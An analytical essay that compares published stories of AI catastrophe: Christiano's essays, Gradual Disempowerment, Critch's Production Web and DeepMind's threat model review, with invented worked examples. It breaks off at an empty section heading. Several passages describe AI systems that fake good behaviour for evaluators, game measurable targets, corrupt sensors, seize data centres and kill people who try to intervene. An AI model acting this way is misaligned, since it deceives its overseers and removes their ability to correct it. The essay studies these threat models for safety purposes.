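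The hard part is choosing how generally to describe the mechanism. Every story about AI would count as a dramatization of the ancient idea that a powerful technology harms the people who rely on it. But every story would seem new if the description included the companies and the year, because no earlier text would match those details. *Threat Model Literature Review*, published by DeepMind's AGI safety team in 2022, has this problem with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that capable AI systems would seek power. The review praises the argument for covering many other threat models, but notes that this could also be a weakness because specificity is important.

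A workable rule is to treat two restatements as the same mechanism if the same remedy would break both. By this rule, the two halves of *What failure looks like* contain different mechanisms, even though both could be called misalignment, because better crime statistics would help only in the first. The rule is rough, and the remedy has to act on one particular causal step, since a complete ban on AI would break every mechanism in the genre.

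AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a good place to start the search. The spreadsheet lines up claims from papers, blog posts and shared Google documents, including steps taken from longer arguments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks scenarios into causal pathways, which makes it easier to compare two scenarios link by link. Neither will help much with an idea that economists or safety engineers described decades ago in different terms. Fiction is even harder to search because catalogues list novels by subject and almost never by causal mechanism.

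### What it means to imagine an event first

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into events that people have observed, events that people have imagined but not observed, and events that, in their phrase, God alone knows. Events move in one direction, from the third class to the second when somebody imagines them, and then to the first if they happen. A story moves an event into the imagined class when it is the first to describe the event and gives enough detail for others to judge how likely and how harmful it would be.

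Stories of AI failure are meant to counter what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing on record is the worst that can happen. Analysts who count only observed disasters leave out every imagined one, however likely.

The model assumes that there are no imagined events at the start and that each completed story adds one, so every story is a discovery by definition. It also assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event. In practice, the imagined class already contains many events, and people forget them or never had access to them. A writer in 2026 may reinvent something from a 1983 engineering paper. The story is as useful as a discovery to officials who had never heard of the idea, but it adds nothing new to the field.

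An event is also different from a mechanism. Nerve agent attacks on a subway and on a stadium are two events, and an insurer would want to price them separately, but they share one mechanism. One event can also have several mechanisms. People imagined machines taking over the world long before anyone built a computer, but a story with a new route to takeover still adds a mechanism.

### How similar the known stories are

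The DeepMind reviewers sorted ten threat models by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in the objective or feedback it is trained on. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that worked during training and keeps pursuing it in situations where it no longer matches what people want. The path is either a misaligned system that seeks power or the interaction of many systems.

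The reviewers found that many of the models contain similar arguments. Five of the ten combine specification gaming with goal misgeneralization and end with a system seeking power. These are by Carlsmith, Christiano (the second half of *What failure looks like*), Shah, Ajeya Cotra, and Richard Ngo. Models by Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger reach the same end through goal misgeneralization alone, and one by Michael Cohen and colleagues does so through specification gaming alone. Only Critch's multipolar story and the first half of *What failure looks like* take the path through many interacting systems.

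Even that much variety comes partly from a choice the reviewers made. Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined systems seeking power in the first half of his essay too, but the reviewers analysed a version without power-seeking, partly because that version differed most from the other models.

Clarke and Martin compared seven takeover scenarios using three variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and whether the misalignment is outer (a bad training objective) or inner (a different goal the system learned in training).

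| Scenario | Progress | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner |
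| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

Three of the rows are identical. Clarke and Martin distinguish those stories by how crude the training objective is. In the first half of *What failure looks like*, the systems pursue a rich set of measures that track human wishes fairly well. In Christiano's later alignment failure story, they try to make the world look good to human judges, which they can do by fooling them. In Critch's Production Web, they simply maximize output. With a cruder objective, people lose control sooner and see more accidents beforehand. These predictions are useful, but a cruder objective does not add a causal step.

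Critch emphasizes competition, which would push any set of companies to the same outcome. The three variables can't show whether competition adds a step, because none of them records why people keep deploying the systems. A follow-up to the comparison takes up this question. A story doesn't need to explain why nobody responds to sudden progress, because there is no time to respond. But if progress is gradual, the writer must explain why companies and governments continue for years despite warning signs, and the explanation is usually strong competitive pressure.

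Writers appear to have found far fewer mechanisms than they have written stories. Ten threat models fall into four groups, and seven scenarios differ mostly in speed, number of systems and type of goal. Each of these variables has two values, which makes eight combinations, and the table covers all but one, a sudden jump that produces many systems with inner misalignment. A story about that combination would complete the table without adding a new mechanism.

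But coarse categories make stories look more alike than they are. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a guide written during an internship at the French organization EffiSciences, calls DeepMind's classification inadequate because some technical causes need finer distinctions. Two stories in the same group may still differ at one arrow, and sorting them by group won't show the difference. Both comparisons also begin with misaligned AI, so some resemblance is guaranteed. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* includes other dangers, such as AI making non-AI catastrophes more likely or leaving humanity stuck in a state far short of its potential.

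The similarity is weak evidence that the shared mechanisms are real. It would be stronger if the writers had worked independently, but Christiano, Critch and Kokotajlo wrote six of the seven scenarios between them, in a small field where people read each other's work. The stories seem to have done more to explore what would make a few mechanisms disastrous than to add new ones.

### A worked example

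Here is an invented story:

> In 2031 a marine insurer in Rotterdam cuts premiums for ports whose AI traffic controllers report few near misses. Systems that report honestly look dangerous, so ports drop them. By 2035 nearly every large port runs HarbourMind, which reports almost nothing. Its record is so good that the ports dismiss their human controllers. In March 2036 a storm closes the English Channel. HarbourMind has never handled so many diverted ships, and in port after port it sends them to the same few berths. Two tankers collide and burn for a week. Ports on three continents jam, and nobody remembers how to clear them by hand. Grain rots on waiting ships, and famine spreads through countries that import their food.

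The insurer's discount leads the ports to drop the honest systems, which leaves HarbourMind in nearly every port. The controllers are dismissed because of HarbourMind's record. The storm and HarbourMind's hidden weakness together cause ships to be misdirected, which causes both the collision and the jam. The jam and the lack of controllers together cause the famine.

The burning tankers would probably be the most memorable scene in a film, but they are the easiest thing to delete because the ports still jam without them. The storm can be replaced by something equally unusual, such as a war or a closed canal. The discount can be replaced by another reward for low reports, perhaps from a regulator or the ports' own safety managers.

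The disaster depends on the story's remaining details, so they have to stay. If ports had used many different systems, one system's mistake would have jammed only a few ports, and ships could have gone elsewhere. If the human controllers had kept their jobs, the ports would have been slow for a month. If the insurer had paid inspectors to count near misses independently, the honest systems might have survived, so the story meets the condition that a different action would have prevented the disaster.

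Without the names and places, the mechanism is that buyers judge AI systems by the errors the systems report about themselves, so the systems that report the fewest become the most common, whether or not they make fewer errors. Users see the clean record and remove the human backup. When the hidden errors appear, they appear everywhere at once, and nobody can take over.

The failure in the HarbourMind story may come from a poor detector for near misses combined with market forces, even if HarbourMind wants nothing and deceives no one on purpose. The story doesn't fit neatly into either comparison because both are about how an AI system came to have the wrong goal.

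Each step has a prior statement:

- In 1970 the economist George Akerlof published a model of the used-car market in which buyers can't judge quality, so the owners of good cars withdraw and bad cars take over.
- The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation erodes the skills operators need when the automation fails.
- In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people depend for everything on a machine that no one alive fully understands, and they die when it breaks down.
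- Sienicki and Sienicki note that when essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated.

That leaves the joint effect, in which the market's preference for silent systems also removes the backup. The closest match among the works discussed here is Christiano's later alignment failure story, in which a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and patching such problems one by one gives people a false sense of security. That story doesn't have buyers driving out the honest systems. Its remedy would also be different, because Christiano's auditors are part of the deception, and an independent count of near misses would help only if the counters were honest.

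The tentative verdict is that the mechanism is a new combination. Industrial safety is the obvious field to check next, because managers who reward low accident figures have long had trouble with unreported accidents. A specialist in that field might quickly overturn the verdict.

### Hard cases

Sometimes two people publish the same mechanism at almost the same time, as Cotra and Ngo did in the summer of 2022. Each describes a system that developers train on a wide range of tasks, partly through human feedback. The system comes to understand that it is in training, behaves well while people are judging it, and seeks power when it can. The DeepMind reviewers thought Cotra's threat model might subsume Ngo's.

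Publication dates can't settle who was first, because ideas circulate privately before anyone publishes them. Shah's threat model, for instance, first appeared publicly in the DeepMind review. The fairest approach is to compare both works with texts older than either and give them the same verdict. If the writers worked separately, their agreement suggests that the mechanism follows fairly directly from assumptions they shared, though it is weak evidence that those assumptions are true.

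A mechanism can also be new to AI but already known in economics. In favour of Critch's story, the DeepMind reviewers cite similar problems that society already has without advanced AI, such as fossil fuel companies. They make the same point about the first half of *What failure looks like*, where the precedents include scientific malpractice and social media that profits from outrage. Such precedents make a story more plausible but its mechanism less likely to be new.

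A writer can tell whether a mechanism is new by asking what limited the damage in the older case and whether AI removes that limit. Christiano argues that people have so far used their own judgement to notice and correct bad measures, but that they will eventually be unable to keep up with AI systems. If he is right, the loss of that correction is the step to look for. The reviewers doubt this because people might use AI to improve their own reasoning and keep up. If the old limit still holds, the story has only moved an idea from economics to a new setting.

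The last hard case is a story that makes a vague idea precise. The reviewers object that the second half of *What failure looks like* doesn't explain why training would produce an influence-seeking system. Cotra's account is much more specific. She follows one model, Alex, which a single company trains on human feedback with only basic precautions. Alex learns to plan, works out how its evaluators think, and discovers that appearing safe earns more reward than being honest whenever the two conflict.

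That explanation supplies a causal step missing from the older argument, so it would count as a new mechanism if Hubinger and colleagues had not already described, in 2019, how a system might behave well in training to protect a goal of its own. Cotra added a detailed account of how a company could end up building such a system, which is the development model that Shah found missing from so much of the field. Precise details can also be unnecessary to the threat. The reviewers suspect this of the training method, since any method that produces a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. A fair test is to delete the method from the story and check whether Alex still learns to deceive its evaluators.

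## Stories of gradual loss of control

A story about people gradually losing control of AI has to explain why they don't stop it in time. Christiano offered one explanation in each half of *What failure looks like* and developed a third in a longer story two years later. In January 2025, six researchers added a fourth in a paper that contains almost no story.

### Part I: getting what you can measure

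Christiano opens Part I with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which ones work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Machine learning is largely trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion much faster than advice. He expects a similar gap between raising people's reported satisfaction with life and helping them live well.

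The mechanism has five steps:

1. People give AI systems targets they can measure over a short time, such as profit or the number of complaints.
2. The systems find ways to improve the figures that don't serve the purpose behind them.
3. People notice, and they improve the measure or ban the abuse.
4. The world becomes too complicated for people to make these repairs, so they hand the repairs to AI systems, which also work towards something measurable.
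5. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, so the process continues.

If people did not hand repairs over to the systems, the damage would stay limited, because people would go on catching abuses as they do now. Christiano adds that looking prosperous is easy to measure, so the systems would work towards that too, and people might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

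An example with invented numbers shows why gradual loss of control is hard to foresee. Suppose a police force tells an AI system to reduce monthly complaints, and each increase in computing power lets the system take one more measure, which can either prevent crime or make complaining harder. The first crime prevention measure stops ten crimes a month, and therefore ten complaints. The next ones stop eight, six, four and two, as the easy opportunities run out. Each measure that makes complaining harder removes a net five complaints a month but leads to three more crimes, because offenders learn that their victims' complaints achieve nothing. The system always picks the measure that removes the most complaints.

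| Measures taken | Latest measure | Fall in monthly complaints | Fall in monthly crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevention | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Prevention | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | Prevention | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | Suppression | 29 | 21 |
| 7 | Suppression | 44 | 12 |
| 11 | Suppression | 64 | 0 |
| 12 | Suppression | 69 | −3 |

Up to the third measure, complaints and crimes fall by the same amount, so a trial with a weak system would have looked perfect. For the fourth measure, more prevention would remove only four complaints, while suppression would remove five. The system's goal hasn't changed, but suppression is now the most effective way to reach it. By the twelfth measure, complaints are at their lowest ever, but there is more crime than at the start.

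If the force introduces random audits that uncover half of the suppressed complaints, each suppression measure removes only two and a half. Prevention is again the better choice for the fourth measure, and the fall in crime reaches 28. But a fifth prevention measure would remove only two complaints, so a slightly stronger system that takes a fifth measure would go back to suppression. Because prevention keeps getting less productive, only audits that caught nearly everything would keep working. Christiano claims that people will eventually be unable to design the next audit.

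Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when the authorities rely on them to control the economy. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell applied the idea to social statistics. One of his examples was the Nixon administration's crackdown on crime. He wrote that its main effect was to corrupt the crime figures, because police under-recorded crimes or classed them as less serious. Christiano's police story describes a similar failure, but with AI involved.

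Neither man explained why people would stop being able to correct the figures. But in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act too fast for people to interfere. If people use such a machine, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The remedy for both Wiener's problem and Christiano's is to keep people able to judge what the machines are doing and stop them, so Part I counts as dramatization. Christiano himself noted that nothing in the essay was novel. The closest thing to a new idea is that people keep making corrections, but through AI systems that have the same fault.

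In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Part I was about the future at all, since it looked to him like current events. Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make such an old problem worse. Christiano answered that machine learning mostly means trying things and doing more of what works, which favours goals with quick results. He agreed that advanced AI doesn't have to work this way. Part I therefore depends on AI being developed in a way that keeps it much better at measurable goals than at those people find hard to measure.

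### Part II: systems that seek influence

In Part II, training tries out many ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake, and they would score well too, because doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how common they would be. They could be common, because many different goals lead to seeking influence and few match the intended goal. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is clever enough for seeking influence to help it score well.

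Influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once they exist. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, they reward seeming nice. Catching the systems that are only pretending requires someone who can outthink them. If people can't, they need automated detectors, and the same kind of training could make those detectors seek influence too.

Meanwhile, society comes to rely on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. From then on, systems that behaved well to gain influence may gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave well. A war or a natural disaster sets off a few failures, which put other systems in less familiar conditions, and the breakdown spreads.

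Christiano calls this an instance of optimization daemons. He seems to have added the reference after one commenter described Part II as a new framing of daemons and Wei Dai, a computer scientist, suggested saying so in the essay.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* explains that a strong search process can produce something that is itself good at pursuing goals, called a daemon. Humans count as daemons of natural selection because they have their own goals. In Arbital's AI example, a system optimizes part of itself so heavily that a new optimizer appears inside it and takes over. The new optimizer's goal is something that used to correlate with having more computer memory.

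LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital page to about 2016 and cites a thread with a similar idea on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI. It also lists a 2017 post by the researcher Jessica Taylor about "immune systems" against daemons. Christiano also uses the term "immune systems", for attempts to suppress influence-seekers.

One of Arbital's remedies is to keep the search too weak to create a daemon. This would also prevent the disaster in Part II, so the influence-seekers arise through a known mechanism. Relying less on automation could let society survive the many simultaneous failures in Part II, but it would do nothing about the single AI system in Arbital's example. Earlier writers had also described the steps that lead to the collapse. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough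 not to. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow showed how small failures spread through tightly connected systems.

The scenario was judged to be a new combination of elements, in which many separate AI systems turn against people at about the same time, without planning it, because one shock changes what each stands to gain.

That joint effect is also the weakest part of the story. Richard Ngo argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He noted that the world probably couldn't recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai replied that military commanders across China became warlords in the early twentieth century without any strong coordination. Ngo thought much depended on whether each AI system had the power of a company or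 of a country.

Later, Ngo went back to the essay to quote its examples of influence-seeking and found them all very vague. He couldn't tell whether the collapse required AI control of armies or only of basic infrastructure, or how well the systems had to cooperate. He lowered his confidence in the scenario. The essay has the least detail where it joins several older ideas, so readers can't check whether those ideas fit together.

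### Shulman's criticism

Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, thought the essay's phrasing systematically misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control in it. He cited Dylan Matthews's summary in Vox. In Matthews's version of Part I, people become irrelevant but don't necessarily die out, and after society breaks down, the machines still give advice and some people still take it.

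Vox also took "influence" to mean influence over other people, as when a start-up founder persuades investors. Shulman understood Christiano to be making a broader point, that systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so they become common unless someone weeds them out. On this reading, if the systems can gain more by fighting people than by working for them, they have a reason to fight.

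Persuasion and military control are different mechanisms, so rules against manipulation could help with machines that are too persuasive but would do little about a system that controls an army. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake. He considered control of the military a central example of influence, and he wrote that he should change the word "influence" because it misled people, though the essay still uses it.

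He conceded less about Part I. He expected that people would probably manage to build AI systems that avoid killing anyone, and that videos of the world would still look fine after people had lost control. A story about killer robots might lead readers to think the solution was to train robots not to kill, and so to underestimate the problem. But he did expect AI systems to take over by force soon after people lost control, perhaps within about a year. He accepted that Part I was misleading about this, and said the most misleading part was its last sentence, in which humanity spreads through the stars with its values as a minor force.

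Shulman doubted that the slow decline could last even that long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, while people who could no longer do this would soon lose nearly everything.

Christiano had a good reason to write about the decline, because people can still act during it. But he didn't explain how the decline leads to the final loss of control, and a journalist who summarized the essay filled the gap with a different story. A vague story has fewer details that can turn out wrong, but its readers may each imagine a different mechanism.

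### The 2021 story: sensors, auditors and automated firms

Shulman also reminded Christiano that one of his earlier texts described an AI system that secretly corrupts the sensors people use to check on it. Christiano replied that, in the failures he considered most likely, people would prevent anything that blatant for a long time. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), he imagines that they do so for a long time but eventually fail.

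In one story, AI systems run factories, design robots, invest money and help buy weapons. Soon people can't judge a factory design or an investment by looking at it, so they judge by results. In one early failure, the narrator's AI financial adviser puts his money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, defending drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while corrupting the communications so that everything appears to be fine.

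People fix these problems by penalizing an AI system whenever a fraud eventually comes to light, retraining it on corrected accounts, and checking on cities by satellite. They also audit the auditors and add so many cameras that if one were attacked, a hundred others would record it. These measures work, and the systems learn to make sure that nothing looks suspicious even a year later.

The factories now mostly make parts for other automated factories. To find out whether one of them is producing consumer goods or weapons, people have to ask another AI system. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Life is also improving in every way they can measure.

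Eventually, AI systems break into the sensors or physically destroy them, and seize the data centres. They replace the training data with images of perfect news, which fully satisfies their goal, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The added detail makes it clearer what each part of the story contributes. In one long episode, criminals can steal and kidnap with untraceable drones until new regulations make attacks traceable. The episode helps explain why people trust the system, but the catastrophe would still happen if the episode were removed. The story does need the automated firms, because without them an inspector could walk into a factory and see what it made. The firms also explain how people lose their understanding. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, adds that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the field it will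 work in, and that AI could take over this job too.

In one story, people train AI watchdogs to warn them about danger. At first the warnings lead to real improvements. Later, the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and people can't tell which ones are true. A sceptical auditor always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms people understand, and an ordinary auditor reports that all is well. People stop listening, so they lose the last source of information that doesn't depend on something visibly going wrong.

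The 2021 story combines existing ideas in a new way. Christiano had already described the corrupted sensors, and *What failure looks like* also includes the idea that handling small failures well may leave people without any medium-sized warning. Hospitals and control rooms have long had trouble with staff who ignore alarms because so many are false. In the story, every successful repair removes a visible problem, warnings about invisible problems lose their meaning, and the final failure will not appear in any report.

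The story also deals with both complaints about the 2019 essay. The machines have a definite goal, to make things look good to people, and the story explicitly includes killing. Christiano called it the latest in a long series of gradually improving stories and credited a wider community with refining them. Of the texts discussed here, it is the best evidence that retelling a story can improve it, although Christiano doesn't say which criticism led to which change.

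In the story, he made alignment harder, society more competent at handling AI, and the outcome worse than he expected. He put the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, so it isn't his best guess about the future. He thought a less competent society might collapse much earlier, amid fraud and theft by AI systems. He also left out the large amount of alignment research that people would be doing with AI's help. The story would end differently if that research produced a way to check what the AI systems were doing.

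### Gradual Disempowerment

In all of Christiano's stories, the AI systems have goals that people didn't intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if each AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People can vote, strike or boycott, but much of their protection comes from being needed, which is easy to overlook because people have always been needed.

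The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. People have money to spend mostly because their work is useful to someone. If AI does that work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't, and less money goes to workers. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes it even more attractive to replace them. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated the last tasks, so workers might have little reason to object in the early years.

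In discussing culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw on theories of cultural evolution. Ideas spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without healthy human communities. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, singles this out as a great point.

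The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Kokotajlo says he missed this kind of loop when he wrote *What 2026 looks like*. The harm was small, but the case shows that a cultural pattern can survive partly because machines reproduce it easily.

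States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could provide the revenue and do these jobs. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy, so the effect isn't automatic. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to work, staff the ministries and serve in the army.

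Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep each other in check, because a remedy in one area can cause a loss of control in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who can no longer find work. Their incomes recover, but they now rely on the government, which no longer depends on them. If the government also protects them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read. Companies, meanwhile, can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation.

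The paper lists many earlier statements of its argument. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a future in which competition from AI leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. Robin Hanson had argued that cultures can drift in harmful directions when the pressures that once corrected them weaken. Scholars usually credit the idea of the rentier state to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran. Critch and Stuart Russell had described institutions handing control to AI step by step under competitive pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues say that this category matches theirs. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi welcomed the paper and wrote that he had been trying to make a version of its argument for a while, with little success.

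The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had also proposed a gradual route to catastrophe, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Her mechanism differs from one in which governments stop needing their citizens, because backup systems and stronger institutions could help society absorb a shock but wouldn't restore that need.

*Gradual Disempowerment* combines existing ideas in a new way. Others had explained how people might lose their place in the economy or their influence on culture, and Kulveit and colleagues say they generalized earlier work on single systems. They mainly add an explanation of how these losses reinforce each other and turn attempts to reverse them into further losses.

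There is little sign that they found this by writing a story. The paper has no named characters or dates, and its scenes of the future illustrate points it has already argued. They asked what keeps each institution working for people today, then imagined taking that away. This resembles deleting an event from a story to see whether the ending still follows, except that they applied it to the real world and took the causes from economics and political science. Stories had some indirect influence, because the paper cites Christiano's 2019 essay and other narratives among its forerunners. Kulveit had commented on that essay that year, giving some reasons for careful optimism.

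### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He calls this a social singularity.

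The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that those who resist will lose to competitors who don't, and that a state with AI surveillance and automated police could break up protests before they had any effect. They still think people can intervene, but they expect regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive automation to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies would have strong incentives to get around these limits, which would also be much less effective if only some countries adopted them.

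Jedlička is right that the paper doesn't work out how the struggle would go, and the order of events matters. A strike is powerful while the employer still needs the strikers. Workers who organize before AI can replace them might win lasting rights, but if they wait until wages collapse, they have little left to withhold. An argument can leave the order open, but someone writing the story year by year would have to decide when people became frightened and what power they still had by then. A narrative could add something to the paper here.

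People also disagree about whether the problem would remain if researchers learned to align AI systems reliably. Kulveit and colleagues say it would, because each system could follow its instructions while competition pushed society away from what people want. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter agreed that even complete technical success would leave nobody knowing what to do next. Another disagreed, pointing to corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI system or shut it down.

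Corrigible AI would help, since people could reverse a bad decision. But a company may be able to shut down its AI workers and still be unable to afford it. Alignment might help more by giving ordinary people AI advisers they could trust to warn them early and negotiate for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing such delegates.

Attempts to model gradual loss of control have so far covered only parts of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a flowchart of its economic scenario, in which AI spreads, takes over jobs and leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. The flowchart makes the economic steps easy to check, but it leaves out how a state rescue could make people more dependent. Jedlička discusses a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a technological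 singularity. Ishizaki and Sugiyama assume that limited resources are the only outside interference, so their model can't help settle whether people would resist.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These measures could show that AI was replacing people. To test the mechanism, researchers would also have to find out whether governments become less responsive to their citizens when they rely less on income from human work.

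## Stories of failure among many AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control even if every AI system did as its owner asked. Critch had explored a similar idea four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where he tells several stories of multipolar failure and looks for what they have in common.

### The Production Web

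The main story begins with competing technology companies selling software assistants that read a firm's cash flows, messages and office politics and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage staff directly and even settle quarrels. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry, and some firms replace their chief executives with it.

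The most automated firms can negotiate fastest, and they start trading heavily with one another. Some supply materials, buildings or electricity, and others run robot factories that can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can operate without any outside input. One of the firms develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, almost all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

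The public gets plenty of cheap goods. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The companies are hard to take to court because antitrust policy is based on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting more for less.

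Eventually everyone agrees that the firms' goals don't include keeping people alive. By then people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' sites are well defended. The firms no longer have to please anybody, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch loosely describes each firm as maximizing production in its industry. He adds that the firms' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned to produce good business results early in the boom. Much of the later argument about the story concerns the nature of these objectives.

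### Retelling the story with different actors

Critch then retells the story, marking each change in the text. In the second version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the third, the banks keep up by automating themselves. Governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract more firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens want to shut the web down, but governments find they can't without a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

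A fourth version takes little more than a year. The firms are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), companies that exist as software and make deals by email. Within a year, one of them is building 100,000 free houses a day. As house prices fall, it gives cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise ask regulators to intervene. Other DAOs build factories that build more factories, and the story ends the same way as the earlier versions.

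The versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk just one person out of it.

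In the Production Web, the process is competition to produce, which works as a control loop because fast firms grow and slow ones shrink, whoever they are. Critch describes another such process in a war story, where two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the system retaliates automatically when it detects an attack. In the other, it alerts human officers, who have public orders to retaliate. A system malfunctions, and everyone dies in both versions. Each country is deterring threats with threats, and keeping a person in the loop doesn't help if that person has the same orders as the machine.

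Retelling a story can show a critic that a different event could have the same effect as one in the original, which the critic may miss by deleting events one at a time. A reader who saw only the first Production Web story might want a law requiring automated firms to use ordinary banks. In the third version the banks automate too, so the law would achieve little.

The method's weakness is that whatever stays constant across the stories may be an assumption the writer never thought to change, rather than the cause of the disaster. One reader pointed out that in almost all of Critch's scenarios, a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes revolt. The reader thought more work on the scenarios could address most of these objections.

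A stronger test would vary competition, the suspected cause. Critch varied who automates first and how the regulators fail, but he didn't write a version in which one company has no rivals. If a monopolist's AI managers also ended up destroying the farmland, competition could not be the whole explanation.

### A trap with two firms

An example with invented numbers shows how competition could produce a result that nobody wants. Two firms use AI managers. Each board can require its AI to check important decisions with the board first, or let the AI act alone, which is faster. Firms working at the same speed earn 10 each. If only one board drops the checks, its firm earns 16 and the slower one earns 2. Each unchecked AI also does damage that costs each firm 4, perhaps by polluting water they share.

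| | Firm B keeps checks | Firm B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps checks** | A 10, B 10 | A −2, B 12 |
| **Firm A drops checks** | A 12, B −2 | A 2, B 2 |

Firm A does better without checks whatever Firm B does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B keeps its checks, and 2 instead of −2 if B drops them. Firm B faces the same choice, so both drop their checks and get 2, although both would prefer the 10 they would get by keeping them. If one firm's board then restores the checks, its payoff falls to −2, so it has a reason to drop them again, like the straggler rejoining the group.

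Economists use the word "externality" for harm that a firm does to others without paying for it. Each board counts the 4 that its AI costs its own firm but ignores the 4 that it costs the other. The usual remedy, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, is to tax the harm. A fine of 5 for dropping the checks would make keeping them the better choice in both columns.

Engineers could also solve the problem by making checks quick enough not to slow a firm down. Both firms would then earn 10 before damage whether or not they kept the checks, so a firm that dropped them would gain nothing and would suffer the damage from its own AI.

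The two boards could also agree to keep the checks. Agreement is much harder among thousands of firms in many countries, and Critch notes that antitrust law can hinder it. The table also assumes that an unchecked AI does damage, which is the part of the story Christiano questioned.

### Would the shareholders lose everything?

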